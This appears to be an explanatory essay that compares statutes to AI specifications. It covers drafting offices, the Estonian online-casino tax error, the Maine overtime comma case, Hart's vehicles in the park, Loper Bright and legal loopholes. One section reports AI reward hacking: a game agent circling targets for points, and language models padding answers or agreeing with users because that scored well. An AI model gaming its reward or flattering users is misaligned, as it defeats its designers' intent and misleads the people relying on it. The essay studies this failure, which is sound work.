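# Specification failures when AI systems draft statutes and regulations

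## How laws are drafted and why they resemble specifications

A specification is a text that states what those who act on it must do. Engineers write specifications for bridges and software, and a law can usefully be treated as one too. Its makers want people and officials to behave in a certain way, and the text is their main means of achieving that. A specification failure is a result that the text causes and its makers did not want. The term excludes weak enforcement and lawmakers' later changes of mind, since better wording would fix neither.

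Lawyers have long experience of such failures. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the text of a law. AI researchers now keep running into a similar problem when they write down objectives for their systems. The system meets the objective as written but doesn't do what its designers wanted.

### Statutes, regulations and drafting offices

Legislatures pass statutes, which in Britain are called Acts of Parliament. Agencies and ministers make regulations under powers granted by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the American system. A valid regulation can bind people and courts just as a statute does, and Congress delegates rulemaking power largely because agencies have the technical knowledge to settle the details. An agency must normally publish its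 proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days) and respond to them when it publishes the final rule. A court may strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers.

Most general public law in Britain is delegated legislation of this kind, according to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. With very few exceptions, Parliament cannot amend these instruments, and it rejected only 16 of them between 1950 and June 2022. Few people outside government can therefore correct a badly worded British regulation before it takes effect.

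Legislators rarely write their own bills. In the US House of Representatives, lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel work on most legislation. They work for all sides of an issue and take no position on whether a proposal is wise. The Library of Congress (2024) counted 68 attorneys in the office. In the UK, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which has about 50 people, drafts the government's bills.

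*Working with Parliamentary Counsel* (2011), a guide by Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel for the departments that send it work, describes how the office drafts laws. A department first sends written instructions describing the existing law, the "mischief" (an old legal word for the problem the law is meant to cure) and the proposed remedy. The drafters reply with a text, the department comments, and the drafters revise, over several rounds. Throughout, the drafters also have what the guide calls a challenge function, which is to look for inconsistencies, situations the instructions do not cover, and "avoidance possibilities", meaning ways round the rule. When drafters find such a gap in the instructions, they refer it back to the department, because deciding how to fill it is a policy choice.

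The American office's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists questions that serve the same purpose. They cover who the policy applies to, who will carry it out, what happens to someone who ignores it, when it starts, and which existing laws it conflicts with. The list includes ordinary examples, such as whether a rule for "the States" also covers the District of Columbia and whether a rule for individuals also covers corporations.

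A drafting office does much more than put a finished policy into legal language. Jessica de Mounteney, who heads the British office, told Brecknell (2026) in an interview that instructions range from the perfectly formed to an idea on the back of a cigarette packet. She also said that when something is very hard to draft, the policy usually does not make sense. On that view, the work of drafting tests the policy, and anyone who makes drafting effortless should ask what will test the policy instead.

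### From purpose to behaviour

Suppose a city is losing flats to tourists, and its legislature responds with one sentence: "A person who lets a dwelling for a period of fewer than 30 days shall pay a levy of 10 per cent of the rent." A landlord who lets a flat for a week at $700 owes $70. The purpose of the levy is to return tourist flats to long-term housing, but the sentence doesn't mention tourists or the supply of homes.

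When a law is meant to bring flats back onto the market, policymakers turn that purpose into instructions, and drafters turn the instructions into text. People then interpret the text and act on their interpretation. The law can fail at any of these steps.

A law's supporters may disagree about its purpose. Suppose half the levy's supporters want housing and the other half want revenue. The second group does best if tourist lets continue, so no wording will satisfy both. The officials who write the drafting instructions may then overlook someone, such as a family that lets its own home for two weeks each August while they are away. That home was never going to house a long-term tenant, but the levy still applies to it.

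The text can be wrong even when the instructions are good. A drafter might type "more than" instead of "fewer than". More likely, the drafter will not specify whether the "period" of a guest's stay is the one in the contract or the time the guest actually stays.

Then people have to interpret the words. The landlord does so first, probably without a lawyer. Tax officials interpret them next, in their forms and guidance, and a court does so only if somebody brings a dispute. Each may decide differently whether "rent" includes the cleaning fee.

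Behaviour is the last link, and the one a drafter controls least. As the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel reminds its clients, a bill can only change the law. It can forbid or require conduct, create powers and institutions, or alter the consequences of what people do. The levy alters the consequences of a short let, but it cannot move a tenant into a flat. Even if landlords, officials and judges all agree on what the sentence means, landlords may still start signing 30-day contracts with guests who leave after a week.

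### Language models, rewards and reward hacking

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text, including statutes and contracts. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. When a user asks for a draft law, the program picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the draft is complete. The result therefore looks like a statute, with definitions, exceptions and a starting date. The user's request takes the place of the drafting instructions. If the request leaves something out, the model can ask about it, but it can also fill the gap with whatever its training made likely, and the user may never notice that there was a choice. In January 2026, De Mounteney judged that the models of that time could not do the analysis needed to question a policy proposal.

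Developers usually refine such a model with reinforcement learning: the model produces responses, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that score well. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that attaches a number to each thing a system might do in each situation. Nobody can write out by hand a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often estimate one from human choices. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe the usual method. Evaluators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts those picks:

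$$p(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73 per cent. Other reward functions rely on an AI judge or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure used to train it without doing what the designers meant that measure to capture. In the best-known case, the AI company OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, without finishing the race. Language models do it in less obvious ways. They produce long answers because evaluators tended to prefer length, or agree with the user because agreement scored well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the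 cause as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and a measurable proxy. At first the two rise together. Harder optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs on which the proxy is a poor guide, so the score keeps rising while quality falls. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates this from a related fault, in which a model that has finished training exploits a flaw in a task a user has set it.

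### Why no contract or reward covers every case

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that regulations, like reward functions, define measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but often state only part of their intent. The example levy has a measurable quantity (the rent) and a threshold (30 days) but states none of its intent.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, offer an explanation for this. They start from the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) wants something done and another (the agent) does it. The ideal solution would be a "complete contingent contract", an enforceable agreement that perfectly aligns the agent's interests with the principal's by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars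 have recognised for decades that people can almost never write one.

Contracts are incomplete for several reasons. People cannot imagine every situation, and writing down even the ones they can imagine takes time and money. Some terms would cost too much to enforce. Others are "non-contractible" because no court could verify the facts or nobody can describe them without ambiguity. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide later with better information.

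Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for most of these. Designers may fail to foresee side effects, decide that more design work isn't worth the effort, want a reward that no known technique can implement, or plan to revise the reward as they learn more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Non-contractibility seems to explain the levy best. Lawmakers care whether a flat would otherwise have housed a resident, but a tax office cannot check that, so the rule taxes how long a let lasted instead. A more careful drafter could exempt the family on holiday in August, but would still have to use some stand-in, and a landlord with a good adviser will look for cases where the stand-in and the purpose differ.

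Contracts are always incomplete, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that they work because courts and the surrounding culture supply implied terms. Their example is a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not cover vases. A human worker whose contract also pays per box and omits vases will walk round it. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad name, and she would probably feel ashamed. Adding "do not break vases" to the robot's reward would not be enough, because breaking the vase is sometimes right, for example if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients. The robot lacks the worker's ability to predict which actions her community would condemn.

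Statutes also have outside support of this kind. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give as examples agencies that make vague provisions precise, courts that follow their earlier rulings, judges who may refuse to apply a provision where the result would be absurd, and legislatures that amend statutes. They find hardly any equivalent in the training of AI models on written principles. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose that AI designers borrow methods of legal interpretation, because they see common ground in delegation and in the application of general principles to new situations.

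This support from outside the text can fail, though. The worker steps round the vase because she expects a penalty. A landlord who writes 30-day contracts for week-long stays may expect none, if his neighbours regard tax avoidance as fair play and no court has objected. Then, much like the robot, he has nothing outside the text to fill the gap.

### Limits of the comparison

Three features of law have no close match in the way developers train AI systems.

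A legislature has many members, who may share no single purpose. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, notes that schools of legal thought that otherwise disagree have built on the idea that a body such as Congress has no subjective intention about the hard questions that reach the courts. Soames (2023) gives the example of lawmakers who pass a tax on imported fruit. One group has heard that the bill uses "fruit" in the biological sense, which includes tomatoes, and the other has heard that it uses the culinary sense, which does not. When a shipment of tomatoes and kiwis arrives, the kiwis are taxed on either reading, but it is unclear what the legislature decided about the tomatoes.

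Such splits are sometimes deliberate. As He and colleagues observe, ambiguous wording can win votes from people who each read it differently. Amendments add more authors. Elizabeth Gardiner, de Mounteney's predecessor, likened the process to crafting an elephant and then learning that the legislators wanted a crocodile. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel discourages purpose clauses that merely summarise a bill, though it makes an exception for some particularly complex provisions, because any difference between the summary and the operative text may affect interpretation in ways that are hard to foresee. For real laws, then, "purpose" can only mean purpose as far as anyone can establish it. The example levy is simpler because its purpose is stipulated. The contrast with AI is also one of degree, because a reward model combines the choices of many evaluators, who disagree too.

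A sharper difference is that judges can consider whether a law's drafters wanted a particular result. A training algorithm computes a score and adjusts the model without checking whether the designers wanted a boat that goes in circles. Purposivist judges read a provision in light of its purpose, while textualists keep more closely to the words, so the 30-day contract might fail before one judge and succeed before another. Some legal doctrines let courts look past the text altogether. Still, a court acts only when someone brings a case, usually after the behaviour has begun.

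Legislatures can also patch a law, which means amending it to close a known loophole. A patch could make the levy depend on how long the guest actually stays. AI developers can revise a reward function and train again, so the difference is mostly speed. According to the British drafters' guide, an amending Act can be expected to take at least two years to pass. In that time, a contract devised by one landlord's lawyer could easily become standard across the city. The guide compares Acts to projectiles, which the drafter aims but nobody can steer after launch. Regulations can move faster, though an American agency that amends one must normally go through notice and comment again.

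## Drafting errors, ambiguity and gaps

A landlord who writes 30-day contracts for week-long stays is exploiting the levy, but many specification failures involve no exploitation. The words are wrong, unclear or missing, and people who honestly try to follow them get stuck. Even the one-sentence example levy can fail in five such ways.

A drafting error is a slip that gives the text a meaning nobody involved intended. For example, if a levy meant for tourist flats should cover lets of "fewer than 30 days" but the drafter writes "more than 30 days", ordinary landlords pay the levy and owners of tourist flats don't.

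A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. The levy's "period" could mean the length of the contract or of the actual stay. If a guest signs for 35 days but leaves after ten, the levy applies only on the second reading.

"Dwelling" has a different problem, vagueness, which means that the term has both clear and borderline cases. A flat is clearly a dwelling and a warehouse clearly isn't, but a houseboat or a rented room in the landlord's own home could go either way. Once a court decides that "period" means the actual stay, the case of the 35-day guest is easy, but no similar choice between two meanings of "dwelling" would settle every borderline case.

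A gap is a situation that a rule should cover but doesn't. Suppose a guest cancels, and the landlord refunds the rent after paying the levy. The sentence doesn't cover whether the city then refunds the levy. It doesn't cover two-year tenancies either, but that omission isn't a gap, because the levy was never meant to apply to them. Nobody can identify a gap without some idea of the rule's purpose.

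In a conflict, the law gives two incompatible answers. The second usually comes from another provision, such as an older ordinance that caps all charges on residential rent at 5 per cent. Courts normally apply the later law over the earlier one and the specific law over the general one, but these two principles give opposite results when the older law is the more specific.

To fix a drafting error, someone mainly has to notice it. Resolving an ambiguity requires choosing a reading, and filling a gap requires a policy decision. Vagueness may not need fixing. These categories can overlap, as in Estonia, where a one-word error created a gap.

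### One extra word in Estonia

In December 2025 the Estonian parliament, the Riigikogu, accidentally stopped taxing online casinos. It had meant to cut the tax on remote gambling from 6 per cent to 5.5 per cent in 2026, and then in stages to 4 per cent in 2029.

One section of Estonia's Gambling Tax Act lists the taxable amounts, and another sets a rate for each. Item 5 on the list covers the takings from remote games of chance, such as online roulette, and remote games of skill. The Riigikogu's amending act, *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025), set the 2026 rate for item 5 at 5.5 per cent of the "skill game" amount (*osavusmängu* in Estonian). Remote games of chance therefore stayed on the list but had no rate. Another section of the same act sets the rates for 2027 to 2029 without the extra word, so the error would have affected only 2026.

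The 2026 rate was in a section that rewrote one item of a 2023 amending act, which itself rewrote the Gambling Tax Act. Anyone checking the line had to look up the list in the original act to see that "skill game" covered only half of item 5.

Part of the explanation for how the word got there comes from Tanel Tein, the Eesti 200 member of parliament who led the work on the bill. In a statement reported in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, he said that a comment from the finance ministry in September 2025 added the term unnecessarily, a correction in November removed it, and the version for the second reading brought it back.

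Parliament's papers support the beginning and end of this story, but the word's removal is harder to find in them. The word is already in the Riigikogu's bill 728 SE (2025), which sixteen members introduced on 23 September. The Riigikogu's *Muudatusettepanekute loetelu* (2025), the finance committee's list of amendments for the second reading on 19 November, has 32 entries, and none of them changes the section with the 2026 rates. If somebody deleted the word in November, they probably did so in a working draft and not by formal amendment. Anyone who then assembled the final text from the original bill and the official list would have put the word back. This is a guess, but it fits finance minister Jürgen Ligi's description, in SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026), of a small deletion error that left an extra word in.

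The committee was in a hurry, and its list gives lack of time for analysis as the reason for dropping three proposals. In another mismatch, one amendment on the list requires the finance ministry to review the law's effects by 1 February 2029, but the explanation printed under it gives reasons for a review after one year, by 1 February 2027. The 2029 date became law. Ligi, who disliked the whole bill, pointed out that it had skipped the usual rounds of approval because members of parliament, not the government, had introduced it.

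The Riigikogu passed the bill on 3 December, the president signed it on 18 December, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Who noticed, and what the AI checker did

The error became public on 12 January. Aivar Kokk, an opposition member of the finance committee, had alerted the public broadcaster ERR, according to SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026). Kokk said the issue had already come up in the committee, though it is unclear when, so he may not have been the first to notice it. The Riigikogu Chancellery, parliament's administrative office, learned of the error from ERR's article, a week after somebody first spotted it, according to the trade outlet SBC News (2026).

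Some accounts credit AI with finding the error. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, wrote that an AI "mistake finder" built by a member of the public had flagged it. But *From Slip-Up to Solution*, based on an interview with the tool's builder, former Estonian government chief information officer Luukas Ilves, reports that he first saw the error in the news. He then gave the existing law and the amendment to two AI models, Claude and Gemini, and asked for inconsistencies. Both found the fault at once. The next day he built Apsakaleidja, a website that runs every bill before the Riigikogu through an AI check.

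AI therefore played no part in the discovery. Ilves's test suggests that a model could have caught the error in November if somebody had asked. But he knew there was something to find and had picked out the two texts that had to be compared. At first his tool read only the bills, without the existing law, and he admitted that some of its high-risk warnings were very pedantic. The publicity persuaded the prime minister, Kristen Michal, to encourage parliament to check its bills with AI.

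### What the word cost

Press reports put the loss at €2 million or €4 million because some give the loss for one month and others for the two months the casinos went untaxed. The finance ministry's estimate, reported in ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*, was about €2 million a month, based on earlier averages. The state budget assumed €27 million of remote gambling tax for the year, which would put the two-month loss at €4.5 million, but the budget figure seems to include forms of gambling that never lost their rate, so €4 million is the better estimate. Daily Baltic's *Estonian gaming firms urge stability as parties debate tax cut* (2026) gives a much larger number, €31 million, which is the ministry's estimate of what the planned rate cuts would cost. Parliament chose those cuts, and the finance committee's November 2026 proposal to stop them at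 5.5 per cent was a change of policy rather than a response to a drafting error.

Tein introduced a repair bill on 14 January. The resulting law, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026), deletes one word. Parliament passed it on 10 February, and it took effect on 1 March. Estonian law normally requires six months between passing a tax law and bringing it into force, but the explanatory memorandum, the Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu juurde* (2026), argued that nobody had a legitimate expectation that the mistake would remain. The repair was not retroactive, and SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) reported that the government did not pursue the casinos for January and February.

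Instead, the finance ministry invited them to donate the money. By late February, eight of the country's 41 remote gambling operators had given €497,000, roughly a quarter of what January alone should have brought in. Income tax on the donations raised the total to about €637,000. Only one donor was a foreign company, although foreign companies pay a significant share of this tax. The director of the trade association expected all 14 of his members to pay eventually and called it a matter of reputation. Concern for reputation, which keeps the human worker from knocking over the vase, had led only about a fifth of the operators to donate by February. In August, according to SBC News (2026), the prime minister said the government had already replaced the missing funds for culture, which gambling tax helps to pay for. This protected the theatres, but the state still bore most of the loss.

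In March, after the gambling tax error, the Chancellery dismissed Piia Schults, a committee adviser with more than 30 years' service. *Official dismissed over faulty gambling tax legislation to contest the decision* reports that she called the mistake "terrible" and said she would go to court. The Chancellery's director said that the error had triggered the dismissal but was not its only cause. One of the other complaints was about an interview in which Schults had said that a law needs time to mature. The speaker of parliament had advised against dismissing her.

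Külli Taro, interviewed in ERR News' *Expert*, was fairly even-handed about who was responsible. The adviser's job was to make sure the text matched what the legislators had decided, and she had more than a week after the second reading to check it. But the word came from the ministry's proposals, and the members of the finance committee should have read their own bill. Ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office all handled the text, and each could reasonably assume somebody else had compared the two lists.

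### A comma in Maine

The Estonian parliament's intent was undisputed, but in *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 2017, nobody could determine what the legislature had meant.

Maine requires employers to pay extra for overtime, but it exempted the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution" of perishable food. Oakhurst Dairy's delivery drivers distributed milk but did not pack it. They were owed overtime if "packing for shipment or distribution" was a single activity, but not if "distribution" was a separate exempt activity.

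Both sides had good grammatical arguments. The dairy's lawyers noted that a list normally has an "or" before its final item, and that the drivers' reading left the list without one. They added that Maine's drafting manual tells drafters to omit the comma before the final item, so the missing comma proved nothing. The drivers' lawyers replied that every other exempt activity ended in "-ing", while "distribution" did not, and that it paired naturally with "shipment" as one of two things people pack for.

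The trial judge sided with the dairy. The appeals court found that neither the grammar nor the law's history settled the matter, so it applied Maine's default rule of reading wage laws generously in favour of the workers they protect, and ruled for the drivers. The dairy settled in 2018 for $5 million. By then the legislature had exempted distribution by rewriting the list with semicolons and changing "distribution" to "distributing".

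A comma after "shipment" would have made the dairy's reading almost impossible to dispute. Maine's drafters left it out because they were following their drafting manual, so a convention meant to make statutes uniform helped create the ambiguity. The sentence is also hard to call a drafting error, because there is no evidence that it misstated what legislators intended for drivers, and they may never have considered drivers.

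### A missing line in the 2017 US tax act

The US tax act of 2017 was well over a hundred pages long, and Congress passed it about seven weeks after it was introduced in the House. One of its aims was to let businesses deduct the cost of investments sooner.

A business must usually spread the deduction for a long-lasting asset over a fixed number of years, called the recovery period. Before the act, certain improvements to restaurants, shops and leased premises had a 15-year recovery period. Congress merged these categories into one, "qualified improvement property", and the explanation that accompanied the final bill shows that its negotiators meant to keep the 15 years. But Congress left out the line assigning 15 years to the new category, so the improvements fell into the default category for commercial buildings, which has a 39-year period.

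The missing line had a second effect. The act also let businesses deduct the full cost of many assets immediately, but only if the assets had a recovery period of 20 years or less. Leaving aside some detail about part-years, a restaurant owner who spent $390,000 on a new interior could have deducted all of it at once under the intended law. The enacted text let her deduct only $10,000 a year, less than the $26,000 a year she could have deducted under the old 15-year period.

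The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation acknowledged in 2018 that a technical correction might be necessary. Congress passed the correction in March 2020 as part of an emergency pandemic package, more than two years after the act, whereas Estonia's correction had taken seven weeks.

Congress made its repair retroactive to the start of 2018, which Estonia had not done. Few people object when a legislature refunds tax for past years, but a retroactive tax on casinos would have charged them for a period when the published law contained no rate. A legislature can therefore more fully undo a drafting error that hurts taxpayers than one that favours them.

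### When courts correct a slip

Legislatures are slow, so it would be convenient if judges simply read the law as everyone knows it was meant. Sometimes they do.

The levy's imaginary slip, "more than" for "fewer than", resembles a real one in a 2005 US statute on class actions. The statute let a party ask for an appeal "not less than 7 days" after a court's order. Read literally, this forbids an appeal in the first week and allows one at any time after that. In 2006 the federal appeals court for the western states read "less" as "more". In 2008 the appeals court in Chicago refused to do the same and applied the words as written. Congress ended the disagreement in 2009 by rewriting the clause.

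In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), Lord Nicholls set out a fairly exact test for when British judges may correct a drafting error. A court must be "abundantly sure" of three things: what the provision was meant to do, that the drafter and Parliament failed by oversight to give effect to that purpose, and what, in substance, Parliament would have enacted had it noticed the error. The last condition is a major constraint, because a judge may know that something has gone wrong without knowing which of several repairs the legislature would have chosen. Even a court that is sure of all three may decline to correct the error if the change is too far-reaching, or if courts read that kind of law strictly, as they do criminal law.

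The US Supreme Court has corrected some apparent drafting errors and declined to correct others. In 1993 it held that misplaced quotation marks had not repealed a banking law. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), an amendment had removed five words, "or to the debtor's attorney", from a bankruptcy law. The deletion left the sentence ungrammatical and prevented some lawyers from drawing their fees from a bankrupt client's estate. It looked like an accident, but the remaining text had a workable meaning and the result was not absurd, so the Court left any repair to Congress.

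The legal scholar John Manning made a serious argument for such restraint in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003). He argued that odd wording may reflect a compromise without which a bill would have failed, and a judge who corrects the wording may undo that compromise. People also need to rely on the published text. But no legislator bargained for a deadline that runs backwards, and enforcing it mostly punishes lawyers who assumed that the law made sense.

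The case for a court correcting the Estonian tax law looks strong under Lord Nicholls's conditions. The purpose was on record, the rates for later years showed the intended wording, and the repair was a single word. The Riigikogu's memorandum even described the tax-free reading as erroneous. But the repair would have made the casinos liable for tax, and Estonia's constitution requires that taxes rest on a statute. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board's own list of rates for 2026 also gave 5.5 per cent for remote games of skill, as the faulty text did. Nobody tested the point in court, and given the sums involved, the government may have been wise to prefer a quick amendment.

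### Vagueness: Hart's vehicles in the park

Drafters try to prevent slips and ambiguities, but they often leave terms vague on purpose, and vagueness is hard to avoid anyway. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation of why in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether bicycles, roller skates or a toy car count. General words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and Hart called this feature of language "open texture".

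More careful definitions can only help so much because, in Hart's view, lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and may not have settled what they want until a case comes up. When they banned vehicles from the park, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they had not considered whether to give up some of that quiet for a child with an electric toy car. Somebody has to make that choice later, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle it.

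The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart had made the core sound too easy. Suppose some veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a clear example of a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply even the clear cases without thinking about the rule's purpose. The same problem arises under the levy with a family home let for two weeks each August, which is certainly a dwelling but not obviously one the levy should cover.

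A rented room in an occupied home is closer to Hart's toy car. The room could house a lodger, so a tourist staying there may well displace a resident. But the rent may also be what allows the owner to stay in the city. If the legislature never weighed these effects against each other, it made no decision about such rooms that a reader could find in the word "dwelling".

### Rules, standards and their costs

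*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is the classic analysis of how much of this a legislature should settle in advance. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or an official judges the conduct. Precision in this sense is separate from complexity, since a rule can be very simple and a standard can require a judgment about a dozen factors.

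A rule costs more to make, because somebody has to investigate and decide beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because each person has to guess or pay for advice, and each dispute needs a fresh judgment. A stripped-down version of Kaplow's argument fits in one line. Let $R$ and $S$ be the costs of making the rule and the standard, and let $r$ and $s$ be the costs each time somebody applies them. Over $n$ applications the rule is cheaper when

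$$R + nr < S + ns, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n > \frac{R-S}{s-r}.$$

Suppose that defining exactly which rooms and flats count as dwellings would cost the city $200,000 more than leaving the word undefined, and would save $50 in advice and argument on each short let. With 10,000 short lets a year, the definition would pay for itself after 4,000 lets, in less than five months. If a definition for houseboats cost $10,000 and saved the same amount per let, but the city had only five houseboat lets a year, it would take 40 years to break even. On these invented numbers, a sensible drafter would define rooms and flats and leave houseboats to whoever first has to decide whether one counts as a dwelling.

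The formula leaves out three important things. If the first houseboat owner goes to court and the judgment binds later cases, the standard turns into a rule and $s$ falls for everyone after her, so she has in effect paid for the drafting. More seriously, people do not always buy advice. Under an open term, a cautious owner may give up lets that the law allows, while a bolder one carries on without knowing whether her lets are legal. Neither the formula nor any budget counts the losses from these mistakes. The formula also leaves out the cases that a precise rule gets wrong because its author did not foresee them.

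An open term is a sound choice when cases are rare or very different from one another, or when whoever decides later will know much more than the legislature does now. It is a poor choice when thousands of people in similar situations need an answer quickly. A drafter who did not notice that a term was open has not chosen to leave it open.

### Who fills the term after Loper Bright

An open term such as "dwelling" also gives power to whoever decides what it means when landlords and tax officials disagree. US federal law on whose reading prevails changed in 2024.

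When a statute was silent or ambiguous on a point, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required courts to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* in a dispute over a gap in a fisheries statute. The statute allowed the government to place observers on fishing boats but did not state whether the owners of herring boats had to pay for them. The agency required them to, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and a lower court had upheld the requirement under *Chevron*.

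Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that federal law requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's view and expertise, but they may not defer to the agency merely because the text is unclear. In Roberts's view, even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and courts are good at finding it.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, doubted that many of these questions are about how to read a statute. One of her examples was a law on biological medicines that covers any "protein", which leaves open when a chain of amino acids becomes one. Kagan argued that Congress would want scientists at the Food and Drug Administration to decide that. Hart's account of open texture gives her some support, because if the legislature never settled the point, there may be no best reading to find, only a choice to make. But under *Chevron* an agency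 could choose one way under one president and the opposite way under the next, and people had to plan around both.

If the levy were a federal law, an agency could once have defined "dwelling" for the whole country in a single regulation, and courts would have had to accept any reasonable definition. The agency can still issue that regulation, but a judge who thinks the best reading of the law excludes houseboats will now strike down the part that covers them. Judges in different regions may disagree until the Supreme Court takes up the question. However, a new administration will find it harder to reverse a reading that a court has settled. State courts decide for themselves whether to defer to agencies on state law, and several had stopped doing so before 2024.

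Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still delegate to an agency the power to define a term, or use a word such as "appropriate" to give it some leeway, but it must do so in the text of the statute. Courts then check that the agency stayed within the authority it was given and reasoned properly. Drafters can therefore no longer treat "dwelling" and "dwelling, as the Secretary defines it by regulation" as nearly equivalent in practice.

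## Loopholes: obeying the text while defeating its purpose

Even if the legislature settles what counts as a dwelling and corrects every slip in the example levy, landlords can still avoid some or all of the levy by changing their leases or how they label their charges. One landlord signs week-long guests to 30-day leases that let them leave early without paying for the remaining days, and owes no levy. Another, who charges $1,000 for a week, cuts his levy from $100 to $20 by billing $200 as rent and $800 as cleaning instead of calling the whole sum rent.

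A loophole is a way of complying with a rule's text, fairly read, that defeats the rule's purpose and that its makers did not intend to allow. Other definitions are broader. Huang (2013), in *Leo Katz, Why the Law is So Perverse*, quotes the one in *Black's Law Dictionary*, which covers any way to avoid a rule without violating its literal requirements. By that definition, a landlord who avoids a rule on renting to tourists by selling his flat to a family has used a loophole, even if the legislature hoped landlords would do exactly that.

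### Testing the definition on hard cases

The definition requires a fair reading because literal compliance is too easy to achieve. If cleaning the flat costs $60, a compulsory $800 cleaning charge looks like rent under another name, and a court could fairly treat it as rent. The landlord would then owe the levy and have no loophole. The 30-day lease is a stronger candidate for a loophole, but only if "period" means the length of the contract. Until a court decides, even the landlord cannot know whether he owes the levy.

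It can be just as hard to tell whether conduct defeats a rule's purpose. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (2018) describes how police stopped the football manager Alex Ferguson for driving along the hard shoulder of a jammed British motorway. His lawyer, Nick Freeman, known to the tabloids as "Mr Loophole", argued that Ferguson's upset stomach was a medical emergency, and won. But the exemption exists for people with urgent medical needs, so if the emergency was real, Ferguson used it for its intended purpose.

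An asylum example from the same essay is harder to judge. Ivan, who wants to stay in the United States, posts videos attacking the brutal government of his home country so that it becomes dangerous for him to return. The danger is now real, and asylum exists to protect people from such danger. But he created it to get around the ordinary immigration queue, which also has a purpose. Whether he defeats the law's purpose depends on which of these two purposes counts for more.

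The last condition separates loopholes from deliberate exemptions. A landlord who really lets his flat to a visiting engineer for 31 days pays no levy, because the legislature set the limit at 30. Some exemptions look so odd that outsiders take them for loopholes. Katz and Sandroni (2022) note in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* that many American states forbid a company to reimburse an officer for certain liabilities to the company itself, but let it buy insurance that does much the same. Where a statute expressly permits the insurance, as Delaware's does, the exemption is deliberate. Intentions can also be mixed. Some legislators may want a loophole that their colleagues have not noticed, and a government may knowingly leave one open for years, as Ireland did with the Double Irish, a scheme that multinational companies used to shift profits.

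Loopholes differ from drafting errors in that they depend on how people use the text rather than how it came to be written. An error can open a loophole, but it can also cause a loss when nobody exploits anything. Estonia's online casinos, for example, ran the same games in January 2026 as in December, but the extra word in the law relieved them of the tax.

Illegal evasion fails the compliance condition, usually because it needs concealment. A landlord evades the levy if he leaves a let off his tax return, or if he signs a 30-day lease but secretly agrees with the guest to end it on Sunday. A landlord who uses the lease with free early departure conceals nothing and could show it to the tax office.

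### Katz's theory that loopholes are unavoidable

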